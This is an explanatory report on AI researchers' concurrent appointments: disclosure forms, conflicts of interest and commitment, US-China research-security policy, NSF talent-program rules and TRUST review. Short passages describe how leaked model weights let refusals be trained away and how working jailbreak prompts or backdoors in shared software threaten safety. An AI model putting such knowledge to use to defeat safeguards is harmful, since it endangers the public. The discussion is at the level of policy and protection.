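# Outside Appointments of AI Researchers: Disclosure, Enforcement and the Protection of Safety-Critical Knowledge

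## Outside appointments in AI research and the knowledge they can expose

AI researchers often work for more than one institution at a time. A computer science professor employed by one university may also spend a day a week at a technology company, hold an honorary chair in another country and advise a start-up. Each of these extra posts is a concurrent appointment, which is a paid or honorary post that someone holds at one institution while employed by another.

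Universities have long tolerated outside appointments and often encouraged them. Since 2018, however, US funders, universities and prosecutors have treated some of them as a security problem, especially unreported posts in China. The companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier labs) and the government bodies that test those models (safety institutes) face a similar problem because they draw on the same pool of people. Some proposals would ban certain ties, some would review them case by case, and others would leave collaboration open. The best approach depends on what the posts involve, how many people hold them and what those people know.

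An appointment counts as undisclosed only if the holder was required to report it to an employer or funder and did not. Many second appointments go unnoticed by the public without breaking any rule.

### Kinds of appointment

Seven arrangements cover most cases:

- A joint professorship divides one academic's time, and usually salary, between two universities or between a university and a research institute. The two employers agree the terms with each other.
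- A visiting or honorary post brings a title and often an office, a computer account or access to students. Many carry no pay.
- A part-time industry job makes the researcher a company employee for part of the week, normally with confidentiality terms and a clause on who owns inventions.
- The holder of an advisory seat, on a company's scientific board or a government committee, gives judgment rather than labour, in return for a fee, shares or nothing.
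- A company directorship goes further, because company law obliges a director to act in the company's interest. Academics who found start-ups often hold one.
- A secondment is a loan of staff. The home employer keeps the person on its books while they work elsewhere for a fixed period.
- A talent-program contract comes from a state-backed scheme that recruits researchers working abroad, often by offering them a second post. It may set targets for papers, patents or recruits.

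Some of the best evidence on how academics get such posts comes from a 2016 survey of 2,222 academics in Germany, Japan and the UK, which Hottenrott and Lawson (2021) analysed in *What is behind multiple institutional affiliations in academia?* About 26% had held an outside affiliation for at least a year between 2011 and 2016. Respondents could name more than one purpose for a post; 54% of posts involved research, 33% teaching, 14% advice, 7% management and 5% honour. Personal contacts had led to 42% of the posts and the outside institution's own initiative to 25%, so the main employer may never hear from the outside institution. The sample included no computer scientists and nobody based in the United States or China, so the results are a guide to academic habits in general and not to AI.

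### An affiliation on a paper and a contract

The affiliation listed under an author's name records a connection, but a contract creates duties covering hours, deliverables, secrecy and ownership of results. In the survey, 41.5% of second posts came with a paid contract, 36.4% with an unpaid one and 22.1% with no contract at all. Pay is a poor marker of the posts that matter here, because looking only for paid contracts would miss most of the research posts that academics had arranged for themselves. Only 32% of those posts carried a paid contract, yet 46% were abroad, compared with 28% of all second posts.

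A paper's byline can list fewer or more institutions than its author works for. Only 26.4% of the survey's respondents with several affiliations listed them all on their papers, and 42.6% listed just the main one. An author who has just changed jobs may list both institutions while holding one post. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) also describes "paid affiliation", in which an institution pays scientists to print its name even where they have no substantial connection to it.

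The University of Rochester's guidance for its researchers, *International Appointments and Affiliations*, covers posts abroad regardless of pay or title, including honorary, part-time and voluntary ones. It advises researchers to get the terms in writing, translated if necessary, before they accept.

### Conflict of interest and conflict of commitment

A conflict of interest is a private interest, usually financial, that could bias a person's professional judgment. Suppose a professor works part-time for a company that builds language models, and a public agency asks the professor whether the company's newest model is safe. The professor may well answer honestly, but still has a conflict of interest because the job could bias the answer.

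Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, say that any academic with a company affiliation has a conflict of interest by definition. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They acknowledge that this is a strict reading. It would include a professor whose company work has no bearing on anything the university asks them to judge.

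A conflict of commitment arises when outside work takes time or loyalty owed to the main employer. Harvard limited outside work to 20% of a faculty member's total professional effort, and some of its schools were stricter, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Balancing the Professorial and Professional*. A professor who spent two days out of five running a second laboratory abroad would be at 40%. The conflict would exist even if the foreign university paid nothing and the work had no commercial value, so a disclosure form that asked only about money would miss it.

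The two conflicts often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Someone with a conflict of interest can declare it and step aside from a particular decision, while someone with a conflict of commitment has to reduce the outside work or get permission for it. Neither conflict is itself a leak of secret information. A junior engineer on an unpaid visit may know far more secret information than a director with a large shareholding.

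### How common second affiliations are

*The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2019) is the largest count of researchers with multiple affiliations, covering about 22 million articles by 15 million authors in 40 countries, published between 1996 and 2019. It counts an author as having multiple affiliations in a given year if at least one of their articles that year listed more than one institution for them. Multiple affiliations are less common in computer science than the average for all fields, but the second affiliation is more often in another country.

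| Measure | All fields | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one such author, 2001 | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Articles with at least one such author, 2019 | 32.4% | 24.6% |
| Authors with multiple affiliations, 2001 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Authors with multiple affiliations, 2019 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Share of those authors with an affiliation abroad, 2019 | 19.8% | 34.0% |

Multiplying the last two figures for computer science suggests that about 4% of authors in the field listed a second institution in another country in 2019. This is a rough estimate because the two shares are weighted differently.

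The share of US authors with multiple affiliations was nearly flat, at 13.8% in 1996 and 14.1% in 2019, according to the study's country table, though its text gives a level of about 9%. In China the share rose from 5.5% to 16.0%. In most countries, researchers with a second affiliation abroad most often held it in the United States, while those based in the United States most often held theirs in China.

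Much of the worldwide growth in multiple affiliations is explained by "excellence initiatives", through which many governments concentrate research money in selected universities. This gives institutions a reason to share productive staff. Hottenrott and colleagues compared 17 countries that had such initiatives with a control group that did not. The likelihood that an author listed several affiliations rose about 11 percentage points more in France and Norway than in the control group, 9 points more in Russia and just under 3 in China; there was no significant effect in the UK. Most of the increase was also domestic. A rising count of second affiliations is therefore weak evidence of foreign recruitment.

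Ties to companies look rare in these data. In computer science, 4.2% of multiple affiliations paired a university with a company, and another 15.2% paired a university with an organisation of unknown type. When the researchers checked 100 unknown organisations by hand, they found that 20 were companies. If that proportion holds in computer science, the company share is closer to 7%.

Even that may understate the position in AI, because the study drew its sample from journals and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the standard databases omit or misrecord papers from two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They extracted affiliations directly from 20,549 of those papers, published from 2010 to 2023, and classed 1,919 of them, about 9%, as joint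 work between universities and companies. In NLP the overlap is larger. Bosten and Kleinberg found at least one industry author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers, with a peak of 36% in 2022. But both studies count papers, so their totals don't distinguish a professor who also works for Microsoft from one who writes with a Microsoft employee.

Social media research, a neighbouring field, shows that bylines can leave out many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) traced the company ties of 1,210 authors through printed affiliations, competing-interest statements, the rest of the manuscript and a wider search. It found that even authors with ten years of industry funding and collaboration disclosed their ties in only about 58% of papers. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, so averages are a poor guide to the ties of the most connected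 researchers.

Publication data do not show pay, hours, secrecy terms or whether the main employer knows about the second post. They also miss every appointment that produces no paper, which probably includes most directorships and advisory seats. The number of undisclosed appointments therefore cannot be calculated from these data. *The global rise in academic authors reporting multiple institutional affiliations* (LSE, 2021), by the team behind the 22-million-article study, called for more research into the contracts behind the affiliations.

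### Passing and lasting ties

A second address on a paper may reflect a sabbatical or a decade of shared employment. Schlager and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using Austrian publications from 2013 to 2023. They recorded a link whenever an author listed two Austrian organisations together, which gave 44,298 links. They then kept only the pairs that the same author listed again at least two years later, which left 29,881 links, about two thirds.

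Universities shared researchers with one another heavily in both the full and the filtered set. Among pairings of different types of organisation, only those between universities and research institutes were more frequent than the statistical baseline in both sets, once the model allowed for size and travel time. The study describes ties involving companies, government bodies and hospitals as often short-lived. But its estimates suggest that ties between universities and companies are rare to begin with, more than that they end unusually fast, since the coefficient is strongly negative in the full set (−1.65) and hardly changes in the filtered one (−1.76).

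How long an outside appointment lasts matters for conflicts of commitment, because a tie of several years is more likely to come with a budget, students and obligations. Duration is a much weaker guide to the risk of a leak, since copying a file takes minutes and a three-month visitor can do it as easily as a joint professor. The Austrian data also cover only appointments within Austria, not the foreign ones that worry governments most.

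### What a second post can carry

Most of the knowledge researchers take from one job to the other is ordinary science, which universities exist to spread. The University of Rochester guidance lists prepublication data and intellectual property among the things the US government fears losing. AI research also involves safety-critical knowledge, meaning knowledge about AI systems that could cause serious harm if it leaked.

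Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are the clearest case. Anyone who copies them can run the model privately, train away its refusals and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer can revoke access to an unreleased model, but until then whoever has access can use abilities that outsiders have not prepared for, or collect the model's answers to train another model to imitate it.

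Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with harms such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A hostile reader can learn from the results which model is worth stealing and how to get it to use the dangerous capability. Known weaknesses in safeguards are similar to unpatched software vulnerabilities, because a prompt that defeats a model's refusals works for anyone who has it until the developer finds a fix.

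Other knowledge, such as alignment and evaluation methods, reduces risk as it spreads. Alignment methods train a model to act as its developers intend, and evaluation methods measure what it can do and tends to do. A developer without these methods endangers people far beyond its own customers, so withholding them from a rival does little for safety. Sharing them also lets outsiders catch mistakes, since a test that only its inventors have tried may be measuring the wrong thing.

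Research on a single subject can produce both knowledge that is safe to share and knowledge that needs protection. A general procedure for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) helps every developer test its own system, while a list of jailbreaks that still work on a particular model mainly helps attackers. An evaluation's design can be public even when its questions must stay private, because a model trained on the questions would pass without having the property being tested. Some alignment methods also make models more useful, and so more powerful when careless people use them. A weakness that must be kept secret at first may become good teaching material once the developer has fixed it.

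Suppose a professor spends one day a week at a frontier lab, testing a model's safeguards before release. Over a few months, the professor develops a better procedure for finding jailbreaks and uses it to find forty that work. The professor has good reasons to discuss the procedure at the university, whether in a seminar, with a doctoral student or in a paper. Showing that it is effective requires examples. The most convincing examples are the forty jailbreaks, which still work and which the professor could reveal without taking any files out of the lab.

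Exchanging knowledge is one reason researchers take second posts. In Hottenrott and Lawson's survey, 38% of respondents with outside affiliations rated building professional networks as a very important motive, and 33% rated exchanging knowledge as very important. If the lab forbids the professor's university post, the forty prompts stay inside the lab, and the procedure probably does too. If the lab never learns of the post, nobody there can ask whether the professor is about to teach the procedure or the prompts.

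## Three views: ban certain ties, review them by risk, or keep collaboration open

A House committee that wants to ban certain research ties, the university associations that oppose its bill, and the scientists who advise the US government agree that employers and funders should know about outside posts. They disagree about what to do once those posts are disclosed. The committee would forbid ties to institutions on government lists. The universities and the scientific advisers would examine each project and restrict the few that pose a serious danger. Others would keep open research open to everyone and act only against people who break the rules. Almost all of the argument concerns US government grants and China, and little of it concerns frontier labs.

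### Banning ties to listed institutions

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has made the fullest case for bans, in two long investigations. *Fox in the Henhouse* covers research funded by the Department of Defense, and *Containment Breach* covers research funded by the Department of Energy.

The case for banning certain ties begins with the nature of the partner. The Select Committee on the CCP writes that Chinese universities and institutes work under "a state-directed research model that is deeply politicized", and cites Chinese government directives as evidence. In one, five ministries encourage Chinese scholars overseas to take part-time, consulting or honorary posts at Chinese universities, laboratories and companies. They also tell the scholars to use foreign laboratories' equipment and funding to develop technology for China, and to file Chinese patents on discoveries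 they make abroad. The ministries may therefore see an honorary chair as a way to acquire technology, even if an American dean regards it as a courtesy. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens and organisations to help the security services when asked, so a Chinese colleague who promises confidentiality in good faith may be unable to keep the promise.

The committee also argues that the value of working together "goes far beyond what is eventually openly published", because a collaborator sees raw data and unpublished findings, handles the equipment and can question leading experts. In AI, the equivalent might be learning which training runs failed and why, information that papers seldom report.

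Funders usually respond to a risky partnership by imposing conditions, such as extra reporting. The committee found that hardly anyone checks whether researchers keep to these conditions. Defense officials told it they aim to review about 20% of awards, and they do not single out those with conditions. The Department of Energy did not monitor awards after making them, which in the committee's view makes the earlier vetting "meaningless". Researchers and program managers often decide for themselves whether a project counts as fundamental research (research meant for open publication), and both have reasons to decide that it does. A list removes that discretion, and the committee argues that the government's existing lists "already represent vetted national security determinations".

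A stronger argument for banning such ties is that mitigation cannot work at all when the partner answers to a hostile state. An American university can monitor its own laboratory, but it cannot see what happens to the knowledge in Shanghai, and its Chinese partner cannot refuse the security services. The committee's evidence supports a weaker claim, that American agencies have neglected mitigation. The committee itself recommends monitoring every defence award that carries conditions, which would waste money if conditions never worked.

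To show the scale of the problem, the committee counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved Chinese institutions. Just over half involved what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. It counted about 4,350 papers for the Department of Energy, roughly half of them with defence-linked partners. The defence category is broad. It includes the Chinese military and its weapons laboratories, but also the 58 universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, among them Shanghai Jiao Tong, a large general university.

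COGR, an association of research universities, doubts that such counts mean much. In its review of a later report that used the same method, it relayed two objections. The first is that co-authorship does not show how closely researchers worked together, or whether they collaborated at all. The second is that publication is slow, so an author's printed affiliation may be a job that began after the research ended.

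The committee's individual cases are more telling, and some involve concurrent appointments. A scientist at the Carnegie Institution, a private US research organisation, held a post at a Chinese state laboratory for nearly a decade while doing US-funded research on nitrogen and high-pressure physics. China chose him for the Thousand Talents Program, its best-known talent program, and in 2015 gave him its highest award for foreigners. Chinese news articles then credited his team with progress towards more powerful explosives and a new generation of nuclear weapons. The link to weapons comes from Chinese sources, and the committee calls it an allegation. In another case, the Chinese Academy of Engineering credited a US professor's 12-year partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for advanced weapons. An organisation praising its foreign partner may well exaggerate,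 but the subject of the work is not in doubt. Supporters of a ban would object to both ties even if the researchers had fully disclosed them.

The committee's AI examples are less alarming. In 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University published a paper on Markov decision processes with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and at Beihang University, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty, and it underlies much of the theory of how AI systems learn from rewards. A US Navy grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems partly funded the work. The committee says the military use is clear. A defender of open research would reply that the basic mathematics has been in textbooks for decades and that anyone can read the paper.

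The committee wants the Defense Department to prohibit joint research with every organisation on any federal restricted-entity list (a list of those with which the government limits dealings on security or foreign-policy grounds). It wants the ban to cover the 58 universities too, even those not on a list. Its bill, the SAFE Research Act, goes further and, according to COGR's summary, would cut off federal funding to scientists who had collaborated in the previous five years with anyone "affiliated with a hostile foreign entity". Co-writing a paper or advising a doctoral student would count as collaboration. Researchers who cut such ties within 90 days of the bill's passage would avoid the penalty, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

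Parts of the government have moved in this direction. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. In a press release, the Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by John Moolenaar, welcomed the end of more than 80 collaborations after Pentagon audits (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

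Critics say that such measures single out Chinese researchers. The Select Committee on the CCP replies that Beijing singles them out, through policies that target people of Chinese descent, and that the United States "does not target individuals for who they are". A list-based ban is arguably neutral, since it depends on the institution and applies to anyone who holds a post there. But the committee does not always keep to that principle. In its energy investigation, it also objects to the nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals who work at or visit the Department of Energy's laboratories, and writes that the risk "is not limited to individual misconduct".

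Despite its critical tone, the committee accepts that global collaboration is essential to innovation, that many of the partnerships it criticises may fall within the legal definition of fundamental research, and that transfers of know-how often break no export or secrecy rules. It also asks the Defense Department for a damage assessment to establish whether joint research contributed to secret US weapons programmes and whether China's military obtained the same advances, which implies that neither is yet known.

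### Disclosing everything and restricting by risk

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US basic research, asked for advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) found real problems but opposed new restrictions on fundamental research. It concluded that disclosure "presents our main defense against foreign influence".

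Disclosure can protect knowledge in two ways. A professor may run one laboratory in the United States on federal money and another abroad on a related subject, without the US university knowing about the second. The professor may then use results from the US laboratory in the foreign one to keep the foreign funding. If both institutions know about both laboratories, they can make sure that the projects don't substantially overlap. Disclosure also removes a means of blackmail. Some talent-program contracts forbid researchers to tell their home institution about the contract. Once researchers have kept that secret, the foreign sponsor can threaten to expose them.

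JASON said that universities and the NSF should treat a failure to disclose like faked data or plagiarism, for which the punishments include dismissal and a bar on further grants. It also said that anyone in a talent program should hand over the full contract. JASON drew up questions for researchers to ask before they agree to a partnership, such as where the money comes from, who will control publication, how a participant can leave and whether any of the terms are secret. A similar list for institutions, based on one from MIT, ends with a question about the risk of not engaging, which institutions could not weigh case by case under a fixed list of banned partners.

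JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) explains how the NSF could restrict research according to its risk. It advises judging each project individually, because projects within a field differ too much. Quantum sensors, for example, include many kinds of device, which are at different stages of development and have entirely different military uses. A project is sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". JASON expected few NSF projects to meet that test, and even fewer to need the strictest treatment.

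| Type of research | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most basic research | None | Researchers publish and collaborate as usual |
| Sensitive | Mitigations; the research stays open | Narrower scope, more frequent reports, security training, better computer security |
| Highly sensitive | Controls; the research is no longer open | Limits on who may take part, approval before publication, classification |

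Controls end a project's exemption from export rules, so its researchers must keep the results from foreign colleagues and students. JASON warned that controls would make research more expensive, lead some universities to refuse the work and deter foreign students. It also doubted that they would stop a determined rival of comparable strength. In its view, controls make most sense where the United States has a clear lead and can slow down without losing it. If another country is ahead, Americans may learn more from cooperation than they give away. If the two are level, controls could make the United States lose the race.

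AAU and APLU (2025), two associations that represent most of the large US research universities, defend the risk reviews that Congress has already put into law. They wrote to the congressional armed services committees to oppose the SAFE Research Act, saying that existing reviews and safeguards "are working". They argued that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover joint work with a former student who went home to China because a US visa required it. They also said that collaboration shows Americans where China has pulled ahead, so ending it "foists a blindfold on the United States". The associations quoted the Defense Department's own guidance that attempts to constrain open research are "likely to be counterproductive". STM and AAP (2025), two associations of publishers, also told Congress that the bill would "inadvertently undermine our nation's security and prosperity".

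The universities have money and students at stake, and their letter does not measure how well the current system works. AAU's *Securing University Research Against Foreign Threats* (2025), a briefing from the same month, urges Congress to let the existing rules take effect, so some of them can hardly have been shown to work yet. The universities also warn in their letter that agencies are losing the staff who handle research security. Those losses are a bigger problem for case-by-case review than for a ban, because each case needs staff to review it.

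Supporters of risk review also make concessions. AAU and APLU accept that the government must prohibit some collaborations outright. In 2019 JASON admitted that the scale of foreign influence was "poorly defined", though it thought the situation was getting worse. By 2024 JASON was less sure that working with China was worthwhile. China was steering basic research towards military needs and restricting the flow of information out of the country, which "may severely limit the benefits" of collaboration.

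The best argument for JASON's approach is that it would do little harm if the threat turned out to be exaggerated. The group considered that possibility in 2019 and concluded that honest disclosure and careful thought before signing an agreement are good practice in any case. A ban, by contrast, would mostly end harmless ties if few ties leak anything important.

The NSF accepted JASON's 2019 recommendations with caveats, according to AIP. It is now moving from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted entities, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

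### Keeping open research open

The case for openness rests on a Cold War precedent. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was trying to acquire Western military technology, and US officials worried that universities were an easy source. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded in 1982 that, compared with other channels, open scientific communication "does not present a material danger from near-term military implications". The panel thought that most university research should be completely open, some should be classified, and a small "gray area" in between should have limited restrictions.

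President Reagan turned the panel's main conclusion into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly". Under the directive, the products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, so the directive omits the panel's grey area. It applies to federally funded research and allows exceptions that Congress writes into law. A statute such as the SAFE Research Act would therefore not breach NSDD-189, even if it departed from the directive's spirit.

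Both JASON studies endorse NSDD-189. When JASON presented its later work to COGR, it told the universities that "openness is often of net benefit to national security". The Select Committee on the CCP calls the directive outdated and says Reagan's officials never meant it to shield all federally funded research, least of all in dealings with authoritarian governments. The committee's best objection is that collaborators gain unpublished knowledge. The usual argument for not restricting fundamental research is that everyone will see the results anyway, but a partner inside the laboratory sees more than others do, and sooner.

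People who favour openness also want the authorities to judge researchers by their conduct, not their origins. The Asian American Scholar Forum and APA Justice, two US advocacy groups, campaigned for this reason against the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. JASON took the same position in 2019, writing that scholars from China "should be judged on their personal actions and not by profiling". It also found that intelligence and law enforcement officials had sometimes misread ordinary academic life. Some of what they took for theft looked to JASON like professors helping former postdoctoral researchers start their own groups, sometimes in another country.

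The argument for openness in AI is mainly about talent. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, described by Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US universities or companies in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still doing research at US institutions. Matt Sheehan, an analyst who co-wrote the study, called American AI companies "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent". Seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China. Analysts such as Sheehan argue that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage.

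The retention figure is good evidence of the gain, but it doesn't measure the risk, because a researcher can stay in California for a decade and still send files abroad. Metz and Tan call fears of theft "not unfounded", but their example is a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. A hacker doesn't need a job at the company or a second one elsewhere, so the case provides little evidence about staff of any nationality.

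Hiring Chinese researchers is also different from letting employees hold posts in China. A lab could keep most of the benefit that Sheehan describes by recruiting freely in Beijing, while still forbidding its staff to work for a Chinese military university. Hiring and outside posts are harder to separate when a rule covers old co-authors and former students as well as current jobs, as the SAFE Research Act would. Hostile language can also drive people away without any rule. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

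### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Some knowledge may be worth sharing with a rival, since an AI accident in China could also harm Americans. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

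That example comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. The 22 authors, who include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, looked for kinds of safety research that countries such as the United States and China could do together. They considered four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in the power grid. And it might give the rival an opening for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The dangers differ across the four areas that they examined:

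- Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This seldom makes AI more capable, and the two sides can limit the checks to agreed facts. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could build in a way to cheat. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make cheating harder.
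- Protocols are written procedures, such as standards for reporting accidents or for protecting model weights. They mostly set down what all sides already know, so there is little to leak. The main worry is that a country will push for standards that suit its own companies.
- Shared infrastructure includes software tools and computing clusters. These serve many purposes, so a rival could use them to build more powerful systems as well as safer ones.
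- Evaluations often need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve its products. Tests for cyberattack skills may also require secret information, whereas tests for biased or false answers do not.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than the other two, but they did not advise against cooperating on those. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. They also did not assess methods for training a model to behave well as a separate area, though a careless rival probably needs these methods most. Their example of a safety technique that also improves performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training.

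Their analysis supports sharing but not secret appointments, because the precautions they suggest depend on both sides agreeing in advance what to share. It also counts against banning all ties to Chinese institutions, which would rule out even joint work on verification and protocols.

### Four questions that divide them

The three camps disagree partly about facts. Nobody has shown how often hidden ties leak protected knowledge. JASON found "enough verified instances to warrant concern and action" in 2019 but could not say how common they were. The House committee's thousands of papers do not show this either, because they record collaborations that the authors announced in print. A ban looks sensible, even if it has serious drawbacks, if leaks through hidden posts are frequent and serious, but disclosure and penalties for misconduct may be enough if such leaks are rare.

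The losses from enforcement are just as uncertain. The Select Committee on the CCP complains that no comprehensive study shows what American researchers gain from working with China's defence-linked institutions. Universities could answer that the committee has not counted what would be lost under a ban. Surveys of scientists and data on their output now provide some evidence, though more about research in general than about AI.

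It is also unclear whether enforcement can be neutral toward researchers of different origins. Those who grew up in China are more likely than others to have studied or worked at a Chinese university, so a list of banned institutions or a universal duty to disclose will affect them most, even though neither is based on ethnicity. Neutral enforcement then depends on whom the authorities choose to investigate and whether they treat similar lapses alike.

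Finally, the case for open collaboration at universities may not extend to AI labs. NSDD-189 protects federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A frontier lab's model weights and its list of working jailbreaks don't fit that description, so the traditional argument for openness does not cover them. JASON's relaxed attitude to early research also relies on the time and money it takes to turn an idea into a weapon. Much of what universities study would take that time and money to weaponize, but a stolen jailbreak can be used the same day.

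## What the rules require: lists of banned partners and case-by-case review

A computer science professor at a US state university might also hold an unpaid honorary chair at Fudan University in Shanghai. In this example, Fudan pays for a visit every summer and supports a doctoral student whom the professor helps supervise. The professor wants an NSF grant to study how to test language models for dangerous abilities. Holding the chair is legal, but the professor has to report it on several forms and may soon have to choose between the chair and the grant.

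### The paperwork for one second post

The biographical sketch is a CV in a standard format, in which applicants must list every academic, professional or institutional post, even a visiting, voluntary or honorary one. The professor must therefore include the Fudan title. The statement of current and pending support covers resources and time. The professor reports the student Fudan supports and the weeks spent in Shanghai there, so that NSF staff can check for overlap with the grant.

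NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) requires universities to keep copies of the contracts for foreign appointments and give them to the NSF on request. JASON had wanted to see the contracts of people in talent programs, but this rule, in force since December 2, 2025, covers any foreign appointment. Professors must also have taken research security training within the past year and must certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The scientist who leads a project must repeat that certification every year.

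The university decides under its own rules whether the professor may hold the chair, and none of these forms grants that permission. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*, for example, lists new foreign appointments, new foreign research support and research consulting among the activities that may need extra review. The university's review is the stage most likely to reveal conflicts of commitment, because the university knows how much of the professor's time it is paying for.

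The university also reports to the NSF each year on any source linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that has given it $50,000 or more. Fudan's payments wouldn't appear in that report, since they go to the professor and the student.

The individual duties apply only to "senior/key personnel", the people an application names as important to the project, so a visiting scholar who works alongside them usually files nothing.

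Researchers often get disclosure forms wrong. In Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, Michael Shannon, a former government investigator, estimated that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75–80% of those have failed to report something. Shannon thought most of the omissions were fixable paperwork errors and 3–5% were deliberate. Shannon works for IPTalons, a start-up that sells risk assessments, and based the estimates on its data, so the figures may be too high. Even if the omission rate were half Shannon's estimate, a missing entry would be poor evidence of bad intent.

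The penalties can still be heavy. In an example on NSF's website, a researcher who had apparently hidden outside support left the country without fully answering a subpoena. NSF then barred the researcher from awards across the federal government for a fixed period.

### What makes a talent program malign

JASON's 2019 study prompted the NSF to start drafting policies on outside appointments, according to *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026). National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, extended the effort to the rest of the government. It directed funding agencies to require disclosure from the researchers they support and to standardize their forms as far as possible. A White House subcommittee then wrote a common biographical sketch form, which the NSF adopted.

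Congress added the rules on talent programs, training and foreign money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Under the act, an arrangement counts as a malign foreign talent recruitment program only if it meets two tests, one on its terms and one on its sponsor.

The test on terms looks at what the researcher receives and gives. The reward can be cash, research funding, free travel or just an honorific title. In exchange, the researcher must do or accept at least one of nine things:

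- transfer non-public information without authorisation
- recruit other people to the program
- take a foreign post, or set up a laboratory or company abroad, in breach of a US grant's terms
- sign a contract that is almost impossible to end
- do work that overlaps with a US grant or limits the capacity to carry it out
- win grants from the sponsoring government for the foreign institution
- leave the US employer or funder out of acknowledgements
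- keep the arrangement secret from them
- have a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the grant's terms

An arrangement meets the sponsorship criterion if the sponsor is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if the institution or program is on one of two Pentagon lists.

The Fudan chair comes with a title and free travel from a Chinese university, so whether it is malign depends on what Fudan requires in return. If the contract requires only an annual lecture and some supervision, the professor can truthfully sign the certification. If page nine requires the professor to recruit two young researchers into the scheme, the chair is malign and the professor cannot take part in the grant. A professor who never had the contract translated might not know which applies.

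The Pentagon's list names six programs, including Thousand Talents, the Changjiang professorships and Russia's Project 5-100. It also covers any other program that fits the legal definition, so a program can be covered without being named. In June 2026, the NSF proposed a wider definition in draft guidance for all its grants. AAVMC, an association of veterinary colleges, objected that the wider definition would restrict many partnerships that have little to do with research. The NSF returned to the statutory definitions in October.

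### Risk review through TRUST

The NSF announced its risk review procedure, TRUST, in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024). The review begins after scientific reviewers have judged a proposal, so the agency spends time only on projects it is likely to fund.

Analysts in the research security office check whether the senior researchers currently hold posts at organisations on several government lists, or receive support that raises concern. They also look for undisclosed posts and funding. A team of five or six people, mostly NSF scientists and program staff, then asks whether the research has foreseeable national security uses. If the team finds a serious concern, the agency works out a plan with the university to reduce the risk.

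In the Fudan case, the analysts would notice the chair at once if the professor had disclosed it. The team would then have to decide whether better tests for dangerous abilities could help China's military. Rebecca Keiser, then the NSF's chief research security official, said in *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) that the agency might explain its worries to the researchers, ask them to give up money from a troubling source or require more frequent reports. The professor could probably keep the chair if Fudan stopped paying for the student.

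Keiser wanted the process to "get to 'yes'", partly because researchers the NSF turned away might look for money elsewhere. But the NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000, and Keiser was "very nervous" about reviewing all its grants this way. The agency started with quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and planned to add AI and other critical technologies later.

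Kelvin Droegemeier, President Trump's former science adviser, warned that applicants would learn to write proposals that don't trigger a review, and that the worrying parts of the work might first appear in annual reports, which the agency reads less closely. Keiser replied that program officers had begun to contact the security office with concerns. That helps only if a program officer notices what the applicant has tried to hide.

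### The NSF's ban on listed partners

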